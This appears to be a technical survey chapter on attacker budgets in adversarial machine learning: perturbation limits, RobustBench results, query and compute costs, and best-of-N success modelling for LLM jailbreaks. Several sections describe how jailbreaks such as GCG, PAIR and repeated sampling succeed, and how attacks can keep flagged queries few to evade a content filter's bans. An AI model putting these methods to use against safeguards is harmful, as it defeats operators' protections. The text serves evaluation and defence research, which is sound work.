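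PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step helps. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying at least ten random starting points and checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the model misclassify more images. They also advise against relying on the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one large step. Its inventors meant it to illustrate how neural networks behave, not as a strong test.

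### Choosing ε

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that a small change to a picture doesn't alter what it shows. If the limit ε is so large that an attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, a model that labels it a truck is correct.

Sensible budgets have an upper limit. With pixel values scaled to $[0, 1]$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues say that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read handwritten digits at 0.3. A more general limit comes from the distance between images of different classes. If a photo of a cat and a photo of a truck are a distance $d$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $d/2$ of both, so at a budget of $d/2$ any classifier must fail on at least one of the two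 photos.

The usual limit of 8/255 is far below these ceilings and doesn't mark any threshold. Its main advantage is that it is widely used. RobustBench records even small departures from it, with a note on the entries of several papers that used 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

The same limit on each value also allows a larger total change in a larger image. The usual budget for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, is 4/255 per value, half the CIFAR-10 budget. But a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the $\ell_2$ norm of the change can reach about 6.1.

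Because no single ε is clearly right, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against a range of budgets. Such a plot would show that model B is better than model A at 0.031 but worse at 0.05, where B gets every image wrong and A still gets one right. The plot should continue until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is probably broken, since an attacker with no limit can always replace the cat with a real truck. Researchers who know the smallest successful distance for each image can draw the curve by sorting these distances. With an attack like PGD, they have to repeat the attack at several budgets.

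Robust accuracy can also change sharply as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 40% at 8/255 and 28% at 12/255, but zero at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, another low-computation method called N-FGSM reached 22.7% at 8/255, against 23.8% for training with ten-step PGD. At 32/255, N-FGSM was at zero and PGD training still had 4.1%. The results at 8/255 don't reveal these drops to zero, which are probably cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained against a weak attack learns to resist that attack and nothing stronger.

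### The best RobustBench results

RobustBench began in 2020, when there were already more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness and it was hard to tell which defences worked. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and an attack that uses only queries. A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all four attacks. This is stricter than testing each attack separately, because different attacks can succeed on different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6, the model's robust accuracy is 70% against the first and 60% against the second, but only 40% against both together.

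The table lists the most robust model for each of the four standard budgets. The $\ell_2$ and ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which studied all 186 robust models on the site.

| Images and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Best known attack |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
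| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | Best known attack |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, attacks reduce an undefended model's accuracy from 94.78% to zero. The best-known early defence, published in 2018, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The record rose by almost 30 points over the next six years, partly because researchers trained larger networks on more images. The current leader used 300 million synthetic images. Progress then seems to have stalled, since Bunzel checked the ranking in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024.

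The $\ell_2$ and ImageNet figures may be a few points too high. Both belong to models that use MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a network after training. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced the added operation in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding, lowered this to 73.10%. Another MeanSparse model dropped from 72.08% to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, a third fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures throughout and therefore names the 75.28% model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but the later attack's result contradicts this.

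Some other corrections are much larger. One defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench marks both as cases where AutoAttack may be unreliable. Its maintainers accept that adaptive attacks are valuable but say they take too long and can't be standardised. The site therefore uses one fixed test, restricts the kinds of models it accepts, and adds better attacks when someone supplies them.

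Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_2$ budget, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points and the others change by half a point or less.

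Whether this loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs an attacker controls. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate. If that model gets every attacked image wrong, the RobustBench leader makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of the images are adversarial. The leader would be worth using at a lower percentage if mistakes on attacked images did more harm than other mistakes, as they well might.

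### What one norm says about another

A model trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes gets only a small guarantee under the $\ell_2$ norm. The largest single change in a perturbation cannot exceed the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm, so a model that withstands every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.031 also withstands every $\ell_2$ change up to 0.031. This is only a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ budget. Conversely, a CIFAR-10 model would have to withstand every $\ell_2$ change up to 1.74 to guarantee that it withstands the usual $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

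Models are often more robust than the guarantee implies. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained models against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and also tested them on unseen $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Small changes to the architecture, mainly to the first layers, improved robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and improved robustness to the unseen attacks even more. The architecture, as well as the training budget, therefore affects how far robustness carries over to other types of attack.

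Bunzel describes an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 as a weaker threat than an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The RobustBench records are consistent with this, at 87% robust accuracy for the $\ell_2$ budget and 74% for the $\ell_\infty$ budget, though different models hold them. This ordering has been observed in trained neural networks and doesn't follow from the sizes of the two budgets, since the linear classifier with a single nonzero weight was far more vulnerable to the $\ell_2$ attacker.

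Testing under several norms is therefore sensible if the budgets are comparable. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness tests, argues that such testing exposes failures that testing under a single norm misses. It describes tests of ten RobustBench models with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 2.0. A budget of 2.0 includes every change within the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget and many more, so a model's true robust accuracy can't be higher under the $\ell_2$ budget than under the $\ell_\infty$ one. A low score at 2.0 wouldn't prove that the model is particularly weak against $\ell_2$ attacks.

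### A limit on the whole image and on each pixel

Researchers can also combine norms. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, limit both the average change over an image and the change to each value. For an image with $D$ values, the attacker may use any $\delta$ that keeps the image values between 0 and 1 and satisfies

$$\lvert\delta_i\rvert \le E_i \;\text{ for every } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_1}{D}\le b$$

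The average limit $b$ is 4/255. The cap $E_i$ varies at random from one pixel to the next, with a mean of about 12/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the total budget is 3,072 × 4/255, or about 48. Without the caps, the attacker could use this budget to change 48 values from 0 to 1. With caps of exactly 12/255, they could change at most a third of the values by the full 12/255.

The projection first cuts each change down to its cap, then clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and finally applies the $\ell_1$ projection to the whole image. The last step only makes changes smaller, so it can't break the first two limits. The resulting image is always within the budget, but it isn't necessarily the nearest one that is.

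Shirian and Vadaei contribute an attack that favours pixels to which the model is sensitive; they don't claim to have invented the joint limit. Older attacks, adapted to the same limits, put about 11% of their total change into the most sensitive tenth of the image, while the new one put 19% to 30% there. Over ten combinations of model and dataset, its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than the best adapted attack's. Because the budget was identical, measuring robust accuracy with the older attacks would have overestimated it by the same margin.

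However, Shirian and Vadaei report that an existing specialised $\ell_1$ attack remains stronger in a separate comparison. It's also hard to say which attacker the joint limit describes, because the caps are drawn at random rather than based on what a person would notice in each part of the image.

### Patches, shifts and perceptual distance

A sticker can completely change a few pixels of an image and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers usually limit the share of the image that such a patch covers and let the attacker choose its contents. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but if it turns that area from black to white, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is $\sqrt{75}$, or about 8.7, which is more than 17 times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. A patch budget resembles an $\ell_0$ budget, except that the altered pixels must lie together. The threat model must also state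 whether the attacker can choose the patch's location.

Norms can also be large when a person sees almost no difference. If an attacker takes an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, and shifts it sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, yet the picture looks the same.

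In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker several small budgets at once. The attacker could add noise of up to 8/255, rotate the image by up to 7.5 degrees, shift it by up to 3.2 pixels, and warp it by moving each pixel up to 1.6 pixels. They compared the results using two measures of how different two images look. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal values.

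Jordan and colleagues proved that noise and warping together can produce images that neither can produce alone, if the original has both flat and high-contrast areas. In a clear blue sky, moving pixels changes nothing because neighbouring pixels have the same colour, but noise can still change them. At the edge between a black roof and a white wall, noise can change a pixel only slightly, while warping can turn a black pixel white.

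In experiments, attacks that combined several types of perturbation fooled classifiers far more often than single attacks that distorted the image by the same perceptual measure. Adversarial training against noise did not protect a network from warping, or vice versa. A model that ranks high on RobustBench may therefore still fail on a rotated image. Rotations and shifts are easy to check because they have only a few settings, and a tester can try them all without gradients.

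A perceptual limit reflects what a person would notice better than a norm does, but its accuracy depends on how well the underlying measure matches human perception. LPIPS, one such measure, is itself a neural network, so an attacker might find an image that looks clearly different from the original to a person but has a small LPIPS distance from it.

### Limits on text

For text, the simplest budget limits the number of edits, as in the toy spam filter, where the attacker could replace one or two words. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It is easy to compute but does not reliably show how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to "this medicine is safe" reverses the claim with one edit, and a careful paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning. Testers often add a rule that the meaning must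 stay the same, and then need people or another model to check it.

In a jailbreak, there may be no original text to stay close to, because the user can word a harmful request in any way. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes limiting the prompt itself to text that looks like what people write.

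Their measure counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability that token $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$ is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times the first token occurs:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

They add one to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from the collection don't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then the geometric mean of the seven inverse probabilities:

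$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

Every run of eight tokens in the prompt must have a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. Suppose a common pair of adjacent tokens has a probability of one in a hundred and a very rare pair has a probability of one in a billion. A run with five common pairs and two rare ones has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes, but replacing another common pair with a rare one raises the perplexity to 100,000 and the run fails. The budget therefore allows a typo or an unusual name but not long strings of gibberish.

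Boreiko and colleagues tested five published attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The attacker could send one message, had full access to the model, and couldn't change the operator's instructions. The figures below are average success rates. The last column shows the rates after the researchers adapted each attack to work within the limit.

| Attack | No limit | With the perplexity limit |
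|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG swap individual tokens and normally produce text that nobody would write. Before the researchers adapted them, the limit stopped almost all of their attempts. A test with only the original versions would have suggested that a simple filter solves the problem. The other three attacks are designed to produce readable text, so the limit hardly affected them, but they were much weaker than PRS even when the limit applied to PRS. The success rates are weak evidence about today's leading systems, since the tested models were small open ones from 2024 or earlier.

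A stricter threshold helps more. When the threshold let through only 95% of ordinary text, the success rate of PRS on Llama 2 7B, an early model from Meta, hardly rose above 25%, compared with 63% at the original threshold. An operator who used this setting as a filter would reject one ordinary text in twenty.

A threshold could reject far more requests from users who don't write in English. Even the lenient one rejected 69% of the test requests after translation into Finnish and 29% after translation into German, but none in Chinese and only one of the 300 in English. The collection was meant to contain only English, so the measure partly reflects how rare a language is in it. An attack that works in Finnish may fall outside this threat model even though a Finnish reader would find nothing odd about the prompt.

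Earlier filters measured perplexity with a language model instead of counting pairs. Boreiko and colleagues prefer counts because they are the same for every target model, and because an attacker can fool a neural network that judges text. In a smaller test on 50 requests, PRS succeeded against Llama 2 7B 62% of the time under either kind of filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the filter used the model's own perplexity. A tester with a fixed computing budget could easily exhaust it before the attack worked and conclude that this filter was safer.

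## Limits on queries, computing power and money

A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change the original input, but not how much work they can do to find a change that succeeds. A spammer may need to change only ten words of an advertisement but have to send 100,000 test emails to find out which ten. If the operator notices the test emails and blocks the sender, the attack fails, even though the filter is no better at recognising the altered advertisement.

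### Finding a cheap evasion

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, counted the queries that such a search takes. Their attacker has one spam message and one legitimate message, can submit any other message to the filter, and sees only whether the filter blocks it. A cost function $a(x)$ measures how much worse a message $x$ is for the attacker than the ideal advertisement. In the simplest version, every word added or removed costs one unit. If $c(x)=0$ means that the filter delivers the message, the cheapest evasion costs

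$$\mathrm{MAC} = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

This minimum depends only on the filter and the cost function. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a message whose cost is at or near the minimum. They treated a type of filter as easy to evade if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features $n$, for example as $n^2$ rather than $2^n$.

Linear filters are easy in this sense. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like by changing only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. Filters that only check whether a word is present are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the result is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

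But the attacker doesn't need to know this about every word. They can treat the legitimate message as a heavily altered advertisement that gets through, and improve it step by step:

1. Undo any change that turns out to be unnecessary.
2. Try to replace two changes with one.
3. Repeat until neither step helps.

Suppose the toy spam filter also gives "meeting" a weight of −5. An attacker who has removed "prize" and "free" can't put just one word back, because the filter would block the email. But they can put both back and add "meeting", which brings the score to $4 - 5 = -1$ with one change instead of two. If all changes count equally, this method ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

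Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove any word in a list, either a dictionary of 23,000 words or the 1,000 most common English words in the training data.

| Filter | Word list | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 words | 23 | 261,000 | 6.5 million |
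| Naive Bayes | 1,000 words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The shorter list cut the number of queries by about 90% and required only a few more changes. A spammer who had to pay for each test email would probably choose it, while one with free queries would prefer the dictionary. These figures are too favourable to the attacker because they leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's decision (16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy).

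*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to the larger family of classifiers for which at least one of the two classes forms a convex region. The attacker again needs only polynomially many queries and doesn't have to reconstruct the decision boundary.

Attacks on language models can be just as laborious. GCG, a token-swapping attack published in 2023, adds a short suffix to a harmful request and improves it one token at a time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimising a suffix of only 20 tokens takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries would stop the attack in its second step, whereas a limit on suffix length would hardly hinder it. GCG also needs gradients, so the attacker normally runs it on their own copy of a model, which has no query limit.

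### Success over many attempts

Other attackers of language models don't search at all. They send a harmful request again and again, perhaps with random changes to the spelling, and wait for the model to comply. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is 65% for ten attempts and over 99.9% for a hundred.

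This calculation assumes that every request is equally hard, which is unlikely. A model may give in easily when someone asks for an insulting poem and almost never when someone asks about explosives. Let $\theta$ be the chance of success per attempt on one request, and suppose that it varies between requests according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The share of requests on which all $N$ attempts fail is the average of $(1-\theta)^N$ over this distribution:

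$$\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4.5$, the mean is again 0.1, but the results are very different.

| Attempts per request | Success if every request has $\theta = 0.1$ | Success if $\theta$ follows Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
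| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 93% |

The factors in the product show why. The first attempt fails with probability 4.5/5, or 90%. The second fails with probability 5.5/6, or about 92%, because the easiest requests have already dropped out. The remaining requests keep getting harder, so after nine failures the tenth attempt has a 3.6% chance of success.

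For large $N$, the share of requests that are still unbroken is approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken requests.

Anthropic's coding test of prompt injection shows the same pattern. Attacks succeeded at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 13 against Claude Opus 5. If all the scenarios had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rates per attempt would have led to successes in practically all 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and about 27 against Opus 5.

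### Predicting the budget an attacker needs

Testing a model with thousands of attempts per request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to predict the result from a smaller test. They make $n$ attempts on each request, find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the number of successes, and extrapolate from the observed success rate:

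$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR}_n$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ attempts. If an attacker breaks 80% of requests within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the formula predicts $1 - 0.2 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or about 94%, within 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests using three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which are models that decide whether a reply counts as harmful. They made 10,000 attempts on every request in each of the 12 combinations to have results to check their predictions against. They then predicted success within 1,000 attempts from a sample of 100. Their method was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

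The simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. If a request failed in all 100 attempts, the method predicts that it will never succeed. But if the true rate is one in 500, an attacker has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

Comparing attacks on a single attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and capitals did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts it had overtaken ADV-LLM, and with 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges. ADV-LLM works very well on some requests and almost never on others, and repetition doesn't help much with the second group.

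Feng and colleagues also turn the formula around. Budget@τ is the predicted number of attempts an attacker needs to break a share $\tau$ of the requests:

$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR}_n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example, Budget@95% is about 1,700 attempts. It would be 29 if every request had a success probability of 0.1. Feng and colleagues tested the measure on three of their combinations, using 200 attempts per request.

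| Attack | Target | True Budget@95% | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 466 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 320 | 382 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 223 | 197 |

(Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained to rewrite harmful requests.) These errors of 4% to 19% are small, but the tests were easy because every true budget was less than 2.5 times the number of attempts already made. The exponent $1/\alpha$ makes longer extrapolations much less reliable. For ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.16 and the success rate within 1,000 attempts was 75%. The formula then gives a Budget@95% of about 22 million attempts, but an $\alpha$ of 0.18 would give about 7 million, and anyone is unlikely to test which is right.

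There may be no budget large enough to reach a given success rate. If a model refuses 10% of the requests every time, no number of attempts will succeed on 95% of them. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula for this case. In their checks, the Beta distribution fitted well in nine of the 12 combinations, and the misfits often had too many requests that almost always or almost never worked. They also write at one point that a small $\alpha$ means that risk grows quickly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.

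More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly classifies one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if every reply is harmless. The choice of judge also affected the results in these experiments. With scrambled text, 98% of the requests succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B within 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88% according to the other.

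### When some queries cost more than others

Counting attempts treats them all alike, but an attacker may pay much more for some than for others. Someone who wants to post a banned picture on a social network can upload hundreds of holiday photos without any trouble. If the network's filter flags a few uploads as banned content, it may close the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

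$$Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where every query costs $c_0$ and a query that the filter flags costs an extra $c_{\text{flagged}}$.

The first attack to use only a model's labels needed more than 100,000 queries, and later ones reduced that total by a factor of ten to a thousand. But when Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of these attacks on an image classifier, at least half of each attack's queries fell on the side of the decision boundary that a real filter would flag. The share was 84% for the oldest attack.

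Much of this comes from how attacks measure the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose an attacker has one picture that the filter flags and one that it accepts, and divides the path between them into 10,000 small steps. A binary search tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. It finds the boundary in about 14 queries, but on average the filter flags half of them. The attacker could instead start from the accepted picture and move one step at a time until the filter flags the result. This takes up to 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged.

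The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With only one egg, you have to go up floor by floor, but with two you can try every hundredth floor until the first egg breaks, then test the floors in between with the other. An attacker who searches this way makes at most about 200 queries, two of which are flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around such searches and tested one, a version of RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach the same median perturbation, the original RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the new version needed 311, with only 79 flagged. Meta's published policy at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under such a policy, an attacker would need about 25 accounts per picture with the original attack and about 12 with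 the new version.

That trade is worthwhile at almost any ratio of the two costs, since 86 extra queries avoid 93 flagged ones. The benefit is much less clear with an $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbation. The stealthiest attack of this kind cut the number of flagged queries by about a third but made over 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Based on the published figures, this is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs over 3,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the real ratio on a site like Facebook is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the attack may or may not be an improvement. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes how to adapt the search to any ratio of the two costs.

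*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, objects that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. This is a fair point about operators who review what their filters catch, so the number of queries an attacker can make depends on the operator's monitoring as well as on the model. The commercial detector in the experiment didn't penalise flagged queries, because its customers are expected to send it sexual images.

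### Measuring attacks by computing power

A query budget also doesn't measure how much computation each query takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreaks by how many floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications) they use. Running a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens takes roughly $2NL$ operations, and computing a gradient adds about twice that. The total includes operations by the target model, the judge, and any other model that helps write the prompts.

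The experiments covered three attacks on ten open models, with at most ten steps per request. The first attack puts the request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play. The second, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. The third, GCG, tests 128 candidate suffixes at every step in this version. The results below are for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success |
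|---|---|---|
| Templates | 94% | 23 |
| PAIR | 97% | 39 |
| GCG | 73% | 400 |

An attacker who paid for computation would have no reason to use GCG here, since it cost 17 times as much as the templates and worked less often. But GCG ran for ten steps instead of its usual 500, so these results show only how it performs on a small budget.

The choice of attack also affects which models look safer. With GCG, reaching 50% success cost 20 times as much against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion one, but with the templates it cost only 2.8 times as much. Part of the increase comes from running a model 14 times as large. PAIR had a lower success rate against a Qwen3 model with extra safety training than against the ordinary version (75% versus 98%), but GCG had a higher one (67% versus 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the safety training raised the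 attacker's overall cost, but this doesn't hold for GCG.

The absolute totals may be inaccurate. By the formula above, one run of the 8-billion-parameter judge on a typical input would take about 29 trillion operations, more than several of the published totals for entire attacks. The ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

### The attacker's own model

Attacks like PAIR depend on the quality of the attacker's model, which neither a perturbation budget nor a query budget limits. Experiments by Feng and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the stricter judge, scrambled text succeeded on 89% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, and Jailbreak-R1, a trained attacker, succeeded on 98%. The fitted distributions imply average first-attempt success rates of about 13% for scrambled text and 15% for Jailbreak-R1. Jailbreak-R1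 was only slightly better at first, but its successes were spread more evenly over the requests, so it gained more from repeated attempts.

An attacker's model can also be much more effective against one target than another. The version of ADV-LLM in these tests had learned by attacking Llama 3 8B, a close relative of one of the targets. Against that target, it succeeded on nearly every request within 1,000 attempts, but against GPT-4.1-mini its success rate levelled off at around 75%. It had also trained on requests from the same benchmark that Feng and colleagues used for the test, which may have improved its results.

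The cost of an attack is hard to state because someone who downloads a finished attack model pays only to run it, while whoever trained it paid much more. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to write the prompts for PAIR, so their results can't show what an attacker with a leading commercial model would need to spend.

### Attacker and defender both spend more

Defenders can buy computing power too. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied what happens when attackers and defenders both spend more on it in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They mostly used language models adapted to classification tasks, such as recognising spam, because a wrong label is easier to verify than a harmful reply. Their largest set of models, the Pythia family, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

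The attacker could use more compute by running GCG for more steps on each input, and the defender could use more by doing more adversarial training. In each round of this training, the defender attacked the current model to produce 200 new adversarial examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary examples.

Computing power helped both the attacker and the defender. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the computing power of the model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original training's computing power, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the attacker could raise the success rate again by using more computing power.

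Howe and colleagues plotted the computation needed for a 2% attack success rate against the computation used for defence, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 means that the attacker has to double their computation whenever the defender does. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as much. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation.

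However, larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, large enough models might take more computing power to attack than to defend, though this is a long extrapolation from small classifiers. The comparison also favours the attacker more than it may seem to, because the defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to spend computing power on every input.

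*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed some of these data to estimate how much computation a defender needs, including the search for adversarial examples, to bring GCG's success rate down to 10%. Larger models reached this target with a smaller fraction of the computation originally used to train them. Howe and colleagues had found that larger models need more computation in total to reach a given level of robustness. The two findings are compatible because a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation might need ten times as much for defence, which is a larger total but a much smaller share.

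The attack a defender trains against matters at least as much as how much computing power they use. In the reanalysis, no model of any size reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack that adds random tokens. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial text at the end of the prompt and then moved the text elsewhere. Large models kept most of their robustness when the text came nine tenths of the way through, but no model was reliably robust when it came at the beginning. An attacker can therefore get around this training with little extra effort by putting the text at the beginning.

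A defender can also use more computation each time the model answers. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues as evidence that this can reliably improve robustness. Unlike adversarial training, this kind of defence costs the operator money on every request, including the harmless ones.

### Does raising the cost count as security?

Nasr and colleagues place no limit on the attacker's computing power when they test defences for language models, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how long it takes to break. They don't regard a defence as secure if an attacker can get past it by running a cluster of GPUs for a day. They do accept defences that would take an infeasible amount of computation to break, as in cryptography.

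Ehghaghi and colleagues argue instead that making attacks resource-intensive could protect a system just as well as making them fail, because real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks that are worth using them on. A defender should therefore make attacks demanding enough to deter realistic attackers and needn't aim for perfect robustness.

Both sides appeal to traditional computer security, where engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. But GCG's 256,000 queries are only about $2^{18}$, the number of possible keys in a cipher with an 18-bit key. Modern ciphers commonly use keys of at least 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Running a language model takes far more work than testing a key, but not nearly enough to make up for this difference.

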